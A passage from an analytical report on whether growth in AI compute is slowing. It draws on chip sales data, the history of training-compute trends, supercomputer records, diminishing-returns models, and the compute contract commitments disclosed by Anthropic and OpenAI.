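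The right-hand column is included because Epoch AI's data on AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. Epoch AI expects the gap to have little effect on the growth rate, since these companies made up less than 10% of all the compute sold up to the start of 2024. But they account for a quarter of sales in the first quarter of 2024, so adding them makes growth from 2023 to 2024 look faster than it was. For Nvidia and Google alone, growth was no slower in the year to the third quarter of 2025 than in the year before.

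Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, an average that includes the 2023 surge. The 2.5-fold growth since 2024 is at least as fast, and from a far larger base. Sales also rose in every quarter from early 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, so they kept growing after the surge instead of falling back.

The signs of further slowing since 2024 are not statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because there are only ten full quarters between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2026, and growth varied widely between quarters. Steady growth of 2.5 times a year would mean 26% a quarter, but in the January data, quarterly growth ranged from 12% to 43% between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

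Some of this unevenness follows the release of new chips. Nvidia's sales in H100e grew by about 20% a quarter during the first three quarters of 2024, when it was still selling mainly H100s and H200s, then doubled in the two quarters after Blackwell arrived. An observer in September 2024 could easily have concluded that growth was slowing for good. Observers are in a similar position now with Rubin. Nvidia had started shipping the new chips by October 2026, too late for them to appear in the sales data behind Epoch AI's estimate. If the slowdown is temporary, growth should pick up within two or three quarters of Rubin's arrival, as it did with Blackwell.

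### More money or better chips

The balance between higher spending and better price-performance changed sharply after the surge. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars.

| | 2024 compared with 2023 | 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
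| Compute per dollar | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Compute bought | 3.8 times | 3.1 times |

Growth in spending fell far more than growth in compute, because Blackwell chips provided more compute per dollar, which offset most of the slowdown in spending. Compute per dollar improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The figures for 2024 are somewhat too high, again because the data for 2023 omit several chip designers, but that could not explain the fall in spending growth from 3.1 to 1.6.

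Compute per dollar has improved by an average of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that pace, spending on chips has to grow by about 70% a year for additions of compute to keep growing 2.5 times a year. At the historical 30% improvement, spending would have to almost double each year. The trend may therefore depend as much on how far Rubin lowers the price of a unit of compute as on how much its buyers spend.

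The 49% figure combines a flat stretch with a steep one, so it may not describe any future year. It also reflects any shift toward the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which Epoch AI values at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners.

### TPUs and agents in 2026

Google's chips show the same uneven pattern. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100e because the mix also shifted to more powerful models.

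The doubling in three months started from a low base in the second quarter. Epoch AI's January estimates put TPU sales at about 780,000 chips in the third quarter of 2025, equal to 800,000 H100e. Over the year, the number of chips hardly changed and their compute grew about 2.5 times, the same as the world rate since 2024. The comparison is rough because Broadcom's quarters end about two months before calendar quarters, but it suggests that shipments dipped and recovered between chip generations.

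Broadcom's AI chip revenue has grown faster than that. It reached $16.7 billion in the third fiscal quarter of 2026, 3.2 times the figure a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. The company expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter. These totals include networking equipment and chips for customers other than Google. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had also begun production shipments of Google's next TPU, the 8i, and started shipping a chip for OpenAI.

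Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the AI business might double in 2027. That would be slower dollar growth than in 2026. But if compute per dollar also rose by 49%, twice the revenue would mean about three times the compute, so his forecast is as consistent with sustained growth as with a slowdown. As a seller, Tan also has good reason to sound optimistic.

Growth in 2026 looks even faster on Epoch AI's index of capacity for agentic inference, which rose 4.6-fold in a year. An agent has to keep track of everything it has read and done, and the chips store intermediate results for all of that text. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations can fill a chip's fast memory, forcing operators to move some of the data to other kinds of memory. A chip with more memory and faster links to neighboring chips can therefore do much more agentic work than its peak arithmetic speed suggests.

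Dividing 4.6 by the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute shows that each H100e supported about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. This gain came from better hardware rather than larger purchases. It could reduce future purchases, because buyers need fewer new chips for a given amount of work, or increase them, if cheaper agents attract enough additional use.

### How long the labs can outgrow the world

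In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI explained why the leading labs can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world total for long. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading labs together probably used less than half. The rest served smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics. OpenAI and Anthropic had the revenue and funding to take over more of this capacity, which he calls headroom.

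His illustration starts with two labs that have 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year:

share after *n* years = 20% × (4/3)^*n*

The labs' share of the world's stock reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after a little less than five. Once the labs can no longer raise their share, their stocks can keep quadrupling only if the world's stock quadruples too. By You's calculation, worldwide AI capital spending would then have to more than double every year, even with better chips. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. You thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

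The timing depends mostly on the gap between the two growth rates. You expected the world's stock to keep growing about threefold in 2026, as it had in 2025. But if additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to that rate. The labs may also slow down. OpenAI's forecast of low double-digit gigawatts in 2027 implies that its power will grow about 2.5 times a year, down from 3, although better chips would add to its compute.

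| Yearly growth of the two labs | Yearly growth of the world's stock | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 3.8 | 7.6 |

The two labs' starting share matters less. Epoch AI's later counts put them at 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 18% of the world's running chips if installation takes one quarter, or 24% if it takes two. At You's growth rates, the labs would reach 80% about a year sooner if they started at 24% instead of 18%.

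More seriously, 80% is probably too high a limit. In You's illustration, the world's total compute keeps tripling however large the two labs become, so everyone else's has to grow more slowly each year. The rest of the world can still multiply its compute by 2.75 in the following year when the labs have 20% of the total, but only by 1.5 when they have 60%. Above two-thirds, everyone else's compute has to shrink. The labs would reach that share in about four years, and after that they would need other users to give up chips already running.

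Many of those users would resist, including Meta, which earns most of its money from recommendation systems. Epoch AI also estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, where American labs can hardly rent it. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI want to expand as well. Together, the five labs already had 38% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, assuming a one-quarter lag. If their combined stock grew 4/3 times as fast as the world's, their share would reach 80% in 2.6 years. The two companies therefore have less room to increase their share than its current size suggests.

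The labs' demand may also increase supply, as You allows, because cloud companies and chip makers expand when the labs order more. The surge of 2023 is an example. But buyers were then spending only $4 billion to $16 billion a quarter on AI chips, compared with about $60 billion at the end of 2025. Increasing spending severalfold within a year from the 2025 level would take a much larger part of the economy.

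Better price-performance only modestly reduces the growth in capital spending needed for compute to quadruple each year. If chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, spending would have to grow 3.1 times a year. With the more recent figure of 49%, it would still have to grow 2.7 times a year. At that rate, capital spending that starts at 1% of world output would reach about 19% in three years if output stayed the same. Growing compute 2.5 times a year would require far less, but capital spending would still reach nearly 5% of world output in three years.

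The weakest part of the argument is the evidence for its growth rates. You warns that the data do not support stable trend lines for the labs or for the world, since OpenAI's rate is based on only three year-end figures and the worldwide rate has already changed once. The conclusion depends less on precise rates than the dates do, because no group can grow faster than the world total forever.

Running out of headroom would not stop progress or chip purchases. You points out that the stock of compute can grow for years on flat capital spending, that chips will keep improving, and that researchers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute. The labs' growth would slow to the world's rate, which at present means from about 4 times a year to 2.5. This could happen without canceled orders or idle chips, so a slowdown at the labs in the late 2020s would not by itself show that an investment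 boom had collapsed.

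## Training compute and AI supercomputers since 2010

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip sales start in 2022, just before the boom, so they can't show whether today's purchases continue an older trend. Two longer records help, one of training compute (the total number of operations used to train a single model) and one of the largest AI supercomputers. Training compute and supercomputers were both growing exponentially before the boom, but on far smaller budgets.

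### The tenfold trend and its critics

The best-known early measurement is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* from 2018, which later authors call "AI and Compute". For each model, OpenAI either counted the operations in training or multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually 33%. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about tenfold a year.

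OpenAI thought this growth could last several more years because the largest training runs used hardware costing only millions of dollars, startups were designing cheaper chips, and companies could afford much more hardware. But it said cost would eventually limit the growth.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimates when the growth in compute would become too expensive to continue. The price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The paper starts from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and assumes that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the US government $200 billion. Companies would then reach their limit after 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government after five or six. Much cheaper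 specialized chips might extend the trend to ten years.

The trend ended sooner than that, long before anyone reached those ceilings. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 blog post, found less than one doubling in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. (One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10^15 operations per second.) Training GPT-3 cost only a few million dollars, so a lack of money can't explain why the trend ended early. The early end doesn't contradict Carey, who had called his dates upper bounds.

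Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) repeated the exercise with cloud prices in *AI and Compute* (2022), putting a petaflop/s-day at about $450. On the old trendline, a model would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than annual US GDP in June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP in May 2027. They concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. They also pointed to limited chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many processors.

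Lohn and Musser were right that the tenfold rate would not last. By mid-2025 the old trendline would have reached about 5 billion petaflop/s-days, roughly a thousand times the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. But Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. Lohn and Musser had expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, while researchers turned toward better algorithms and specialized applications. Compute turned out to matter much more than their advice implied. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, which covers a 2023 report, still described demand for the largest models as slowing, although chip sales surged that year.

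After a pause of a few years, the tenfold trend gave way to what this report calls slowing growth. Its critics had correctly shown that the rate was unaffordable, but not that companies would stop buying compute. Their spending ceilings also rose. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle data center for Anthropic at $35 billion, well above the $20 billion that Carey set as the most a company could spend on one experiment. A data center, however, serves many experiments over several years.

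### Fivefold growth, while it was visible

Later researchers collected data on more models and found growth that was slower but lasted much longer. A 2022 paper by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, or grown about fourfold a year. Sevilla and Edu Roldán extended the series to May 2024 in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*. Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

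An even longer series offers only weak evidence against a boom-and-bust pattern. OpenAI extended its data back to 1959 and found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012, with little visible effect from the "AI winters", when funding for the field fell sharply. However, those early estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, and researchers at the time needed very little money to keep up with the trend.

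Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of training runs rose about 3.2-fold a year between 2009 and 2022. A company can easily move from a $1 million run to a $3 million one, but tripling a $10 billion run requires outside investors or a large new source of revenue. This growth is good evidence that developers want more compute whenever they can afford it, but much weaker evidence of how much they can afford now.

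The record is also unreliable for recent closed models, which matter most here. Epoch AI includes only publicly announced models whose training compute it can estimate, and developers of closed models rarely publish the necessary details. Its data on these models are limited after early 2025. The database described in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* covered more than 3,700 models by November 2026, but the largest known run was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, one in late 2026 would have used nearly ten times as much compute, but the public data cannot show whether such a run took place.

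There was some evidence of a real slowdown in the growth of training runs in 2025. Earlier GPT generations had each been about 100 times larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 broke this pattern, after the large GPT-4.5 disappointed many users. Continuing the pattern would have taken about 10^27 operations for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But OpenAI's chip fleet grew an estimated 4.5-fold in the same year. Final training runs use only a small part of a lab's compute, so a pause in their growth doesn't necessarily reduce the lab's chip purchases.

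### Five hundred supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues studied AI supercomputers rather than models. They ran automated web searches for successive 12-day periods, used a language model to extract the names and chip counts of possible systems, and checked each one by hand. They also used company announcements and existing lists. To be included, a system had to be on one campus, contain chips suitable for AI training, and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its time.

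The dataset covers about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. The growth rates are based on 57 of them, which ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

| | Yearly growth, 2019–2025 | Leader in March 2025 (xAI's Colossus) | Extrapolation to June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.5 times | 200,000 H100e | 20 million H100e |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 200,000 | 2 million |
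| Hardware cost, in 2025 dollars | 1.9 times | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 2.0 times | 300 MW | 9 GW |

Performance grew faster than the number of chips because each chip in the leading systems also became about 1.6 times as fast every year. The performance of company-owned systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for government and university systems. Companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% to 80%, so the trend now depends mainly on commercial budgets.

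The 2.5-fold rate matches the growth rate of worldwide chip sales since 2024, and the series starts four years before the surge. This is the best evidence here that recent buying continues an older trend, but the data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They cover about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's.

The growth was also very uneven. The leading system in the data had a capacity of about 3,500 H100e in June 2019 and 24,600 in June 2024, an increase of only about 1.5 times a year. The leading capacity then jumped eightfold in nine months with Colossus. Part of that jump may reflect systems missing from the data, since Epoch AI later estimated that one Google data center in Nebraska already had 80,000 H100e in August 2024. Pilz and colleagues also found several large machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trendline, and including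 them would probably have lowered the growth rate.

The 2030 column is a calculation, not a forecast. Pilz and colleagues considered 2 million chips feasible because that would be 1% to 27% of that year's output under the production estimates they used. The data center would add about $90 billion to the cost of the hardware. They expected power to be the main obstacle and thought developers might respond by spreading training across several sites.

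### The largest data center

More recent figures are above that extrapolation. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity of the world's largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The latest observed record holder was Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, which had 760,000 H100e on May 28, 2026.

Pilz and colleagues' table projects 500,000 H100e for the leading system in June 2026, but this includes only one year of growth after March 2025. Fifteen months of growth at their rate would give about 630,000. Prometheus exceeded that by around a fifth, although Pilz and colleagues measured H100e at 16-bit precision and Epoch AI uses 8-bit. Developers also used more power and money than the table projected to exceed the trend. It projects that the leading system would draw 600 MW and use $14 billion of hardware by then, or about $20 billion including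 the building. New Carlisle, which has slightly less compute than Prometheus, has about 1.1 GW of power and costs $35 billion.

This doesn't establish that growth has sped up. Epoch AI's rate is based on ten record holders over less than two years, starting when the first data centers of the boom opened. When Epoch AI varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1, a range that includes the older rate of 2.5.

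Epoch AI also expected a lull. It projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026, which fits the roughly 1.4 million that SpaceX had across its two complexes by mid-2026. It expected no site to become much larger than that until the second half of 2027. The record would then rise quickly, reaching 3.7 million in January 2028 with Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana. Growth from July 2026 would average about 2.2 times a year.

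If the record for the largest site stays flat in 2027, that would be poor evidence of a bust, because total capacity can still rise quickly as companies fill several huge sites at once. Epoch AI projects that four other sites will reach between 890,000 and 1 million H100e by February 2027. A rising record would be equally weak evidence of a healthy market, since a company may be finishing a data center it ordered years earlier.

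### How training can outgrow the chips

Training compute has grown faster than either supercomputers or worldwide chip sales. This is possible because it depends on more than the number of chips:

training compute = chips used × peak speed per chip × utilization × length of the run

Longer training runs account for much of the difference between the growth in training compute and the growth in supercomputer performance. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company-owned supercomputers, measured at each chip's fastest precision, grew by a factor of 3.0 a year. Run lengths grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, and the two rates multiply to 4.2, close to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

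A developer that spends too long on one training run ends up with a model built on outdated methods and chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical maximum and estimates that frontier runs will reach it around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. If run lengths then stopped growing, fivefold yearly growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

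A lab can also use a larger share of its chips for one training run. SpaceXAI's estimated 203,000 H100e at the end of 2024 could have performed about 5 × 10^27 8-bit operations in a year at 40% utilization, ten times the estimate for training Grok 4. Linking several data centers makes more chips available for one run, and Google and OpenAI have reportedly done this. But chips used for one run are unavailable for experiments and paying users, and the share cannot exceed 100%.

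Lower precision provides a smaller boost. The performance of company-owned supercomputers grew 3.0 times a year at their fastest precision and 2.7 times at a constant 16 bits, so lower precision added about 10% a year. This boost is also running out, since there is little room to reduce precision further.

None of these methods increases the world's stock of chips. Once a lab has exhausted them, it can increase its training compute only as fast as its fleet grows and its chips' performance improves. Growth in training compute could therefore slow sharply while chip purchases continued as before, or continue for a while after purchases had fallen.

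### Would diminishing returns end the buying?

Labs might also stop buying because extra compute no longer improves their models enough. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give this argument a precise form. They start from a formula that earlier researchers fitted to language models:

loss = 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and *C* is training compute. More compute cannot bring the loss below 1.7. Each doubling of compute cuts the part of the loss above 1.7 by about 10%, so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before.

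Gundlach and colleagues then compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on training. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (a factor of 2.8 a year), but only the leader increases its spending, by a factor of 3.6 a year. Under these assumptions, the gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. By year ten it has fallen by more than half, although the leader now spends over 300,000 times as much. If the leader's spending stopped growing after five years, the gap would hardly change.

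This work concerns inequality between developers rather than chip sales, but it implies that a lab has little reason to keep multiplying its stock of chips if the extra spending buys almost no lead over rivals with small budgets.

Their evidence for convergence is mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (pieces of text) to use had moved much closer to the best models on a standard test, but the gap between models of a fixed size and the best models appeared to stay constant or even grow. A later comparison gives little sign of further convergence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models whose weights anyone can download had trailed the best closed models by four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025.

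A small difference in loss can still matter a great deal on long tasks. If one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 99%, they are almost equal on a single step, but on a 50-step task the first succeeds about 8% of the time and the second about 61%. Gundlach and colleagues also find in their model that large developers keep their advantage longer on tasks with more steps. This weakens their conclusion for agents, which labs sell to do long tasks.

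The authors are also unsure that their model applies to reinforcement learning, in which an AI model practices tasks and developers reward its successes. The formula describes how well an AI model imitates a fixed body of human text. Practice can teach skills that the text doesn't contain, and generating the attempts takes a lot of compute. Competition may matter too, because a slightly better AI model can beat a slightly worse one most of the time.

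Diminishing returns could even lead labs to buy more compute. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, points out that steady progress along such a curve takes ever more compute, so progress stays affordable only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep becoming more efficient. The amount of compute needed depends heavily on the exponent. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.155, halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute. With the 0.063 that Lu uses in his illustration, it takes about 60,000 times as much. If the exponent were that low, labs would probably give up on pretraining gains long before they halved the loss.

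If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, a lab can get much better results from the same chips, which gives it another reason to buy fewer. So far, though, the savings have led to more use of AI rather than lower spending on compute. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, but compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic still grew three- to fourfold a year. Rivals soon have similar algorithms, so a lab that wants to stay ahead needs more chips.

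The stronger answer to the diminishing-returns argument is that labs buy chips to run models as well as to lower the loss of the next one. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents work through many such chains in a single task. Gundlach and colleagues reply that this compute may have diminishing returns too, if it only substitutes for training compute. That would limit how much better each answer gets, but total demand also depends on how many tasks people give the models. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

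Labs are also among the heaviest users of their own agents. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so growth will have to slow soon. Epoch AI valued this use at the prices OpenAI charges customers, but the researchers don't pay those prices. Their heavy use shows that agents are useful for AI research, but not that customers will pay for the chips.

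## Contracts for future computing capacity

Frontier labs sign contracts for computing capacity well before they use it, so contracts are better evidence about the years ahead than records of chip sales and training runs, which end with the latest quarter. The strength of this evidence depends on the contract's terms. A lab may owe the money whatever happens, only once the supplier has built the data center, or only until one side gives notice.

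### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to describe its contracts to investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed the required document, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with US regulators on October 26 and amended it several times. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the November 10 version listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

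Much lower totals had circulated in the weeks before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) explains that a September draft listed at least $518 billion, but only for six partners over about ten years. The October filing left the total blank, so reporters added up the parts they could find. Forlini got $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, also counted chip leases and got as much as $750 billion. Anthropic reported a total of $895.4 billion on November 2. Most of the apparent growth therefore came from counting more of the contracts.

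Some of the increase was real, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the minimum owed to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in one week. The final increase of $5.5 billion, between November 2 and November 10, is harder to explain, and EconoTimes gives no reason for it. About $4.1 billion of it falls before the end of 2030, including $0.9 billion in the first year, which would fit a new or enlarged contract lasting several years.

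The commitments had grown much faster earlier in the year. Global Data Center Hub reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's purchase commitments, counted at their fixed or minimum amounts, grew nearly fivefold, from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion. Leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet started grew more than sixfold over the same period, from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. These categories overlap with others in the filing, so adding them up would count some money twice.

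### Which payments are firm

Anthropic's contracts with the three largest cloud companies are take-or-pay, so it owes the minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity. The table's amounts and yearly averages come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
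| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion |

The minimums total $276.2 billion, a little under a third of all the commitments. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some exceptions. It can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver.

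This last right matters because much of the capacity doesn't exist yet. Suppliers earn the money as they build and deliver each block, so a delay postpones both the compute and the payments. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

Cape Fear Advisors found that about $213.8 billion of the November 2 total was conditional or open to termination. Some of it depends on whether a supplier can obtain financing, facilities or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's contract with Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. Nscale, a similar company, has promised only its best efforts to raise the money it needs.

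If the two groups don't overlap, about $405 billion falls in neither, including leases on chips and buildings and contracts for power. Some of this is also take-or-pay, so the firm commitments total at least $276 billion. Some power and data center deals last 20 years, with prices that rise each year and no cap on the fuel costs Anthropic must cover.

These long contracts are weaker evidence of future chip orders than their size suggests. Anthropic plans to reserve buildings and power early and delay larger chip orders until it knows what it needs. If demand is lower than expected, it could still be paying for half-empty data centers in the 2030s, while chip makers would not get those larger orders. Leases on the chips themselves last only about five years. Forlini puts the rent on one group of chips at $125.2 billion, excluding interest.

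Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more Google TPUs between 2028 and 2031. It leaves this estimate out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on prices, how much capacity suppliers deliver and how Anthropic uses it.

### The contract either side can end

The SpaceX contract is now far larger than the version described in May 2026, but it is still much easier to leave. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's original terms of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which let either party end the contract with 90 days' notice. The companies have since postponed the first date for giving notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus with those in Anthropic's October filing.

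| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if the contract runs its full term | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, for two separate agreements |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

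Only a small part of the $120.5 billion is firm. Cape Fear Advisors classifies $45.8 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the first year (the November 2 figure) as longer-term commitments and $4.3 billion as conditional ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is apparently for SpaceX, and is close to what the agreements would cost until either side could leave. A full year of the SpaceX capacity at the full rate would cost $37 billion, so if Anthropic keeps it through September 2027, it could spend well over $70 billion that year.

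An early end to this contract wouldn't be clear evidence of falling demand. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily move the capacity to other customers because frontier AI compute was scarce, or use it for its own models. It might therefore end the contract because another customer had offered more. Anthropic might leave because it had found cheaper long-term capacity, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop SpaceX before its other suppliers. The cancellation would point to a burst only if Anthropic left without replacing the capacity.

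### Growth or a plateau?

Subtracting the amounts due by each date gives a rough schedule for the $900.9 billion.

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The first year's payments are about 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate of $9.9 billion a quarter. Payments after that could follow more than one path. They could start at $70.7 billion and grow 25% a year, or jump to $117 billion a year in late 2027 and stay there. Either way, they would total about $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Cape Fear Advisors gives yearly amounts for part of the obligations, and these rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028. This rise makes an immediate plateau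 less likely, although the amounts exclude leases that haven't begun.

Because Anthropic rents most of its compute, only the yearly increase in its bill pays for additions. Going from the third-quarter rate to $70.7 billion is an increase of about $31 billion. Even if the bill then grew by a steady 25% a year, the increases would be smaller, at about $18 billion in the following year and $22 billion in the year after. Taken alone, the signed contracts imply a jump in additions followed by a drop.

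But this is not a forecast, because Anthropic hasn't finished ordering for the later years. It usually secures compute 12 to 18 months in advance, so its contracts for the next year are probably close to complete, while those for 2029 and 2030 cover only what needed an early commitment. Amodei has also said that the company plans its commitments around growth near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. If so, it will probably sign for more.

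The conditional contracts create a larger uncertainty in the other direction. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion is due after September 2027, but the breakdown doesn't give more precise dates. On the November 2 figures, if all of it were due before the end of 2030, Anthropic's other commitments from October 2027 would average only about $52 billion a year, less than in the first year. If all of it were due later, they would average $116 billion a year. The firm contracts are therefore compatible with either a fall or a substantial rise in spending.

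Capacity plans are less binding but show more clearly how capacity would grow. Peterson (2026) estimated from Anthropic's deals that its capacity would grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to over 30 GW by the end of the decade. In the plan in Parekh's newsletter, Anthropic would pass 15 GW in 2028, leaving about 7.5 GW to add in each of the next two years. The power added each year would then keep growing by roughly a quarter annually, as it does in that plan up to 2028. Both the plans and the payments seem to fit slowing growth best, unless Anthropic keeps adding contracts as quickly as it did in 2026.

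### OpenAI's larger numbers

Public information about OpenAI's commitments comes mostly from its executives, press reports and its suppliers, so the figures are less precise than Anthropic's. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect around $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The second figure covers fewer years and perhaps fewer kinds of spending, so the $800 billion difference isn't simply a cut. But if the $600 billion covers 2026 to 2030, the yearly average still falls from about $175 billion to about $120 billion.

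OpenAI's spending would have to grow about 45% a year from its 2026 budget of about $50 billion to reach a total of $600 billion by the end of 2030. That is much slower growth than in 2026, when the budget roughly tripled.

OpenAI's goal of low double-digit gigawatts for 2027 could mean either slowing or sustained growth, depending on the exact number. If it adds 3.6 GW in 2026 and ends the year with 5.5 GW, the middle of the outside forecasts, it would need another 4.5 GW to reach 10 GW, or 6.5 GW to reach 12 GW. Those additions would be 1.25 and 1.8 times the 2026 addition. If each gigawatt added in 2027 also holds about 1.4 times as much compute as one added in 2026, the compute added would be 1.8 times the 2026 amount in the first case and 2.5 times in the second.

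One of OpenAI's best-known deals was a letter of intent rather than a firm commitment. Nvidia signed it in September 2025, planning to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the lab installed 10 GW of Nvidia systems. In February 2026 Nvidia instead put $30 billion into a funding round. OpenAI still needed chips, so the change doesn't show that its demand had fallen, but counting the $100 billion as committed money would have greatly overstated Nvidia's investment.

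### One order, several totals

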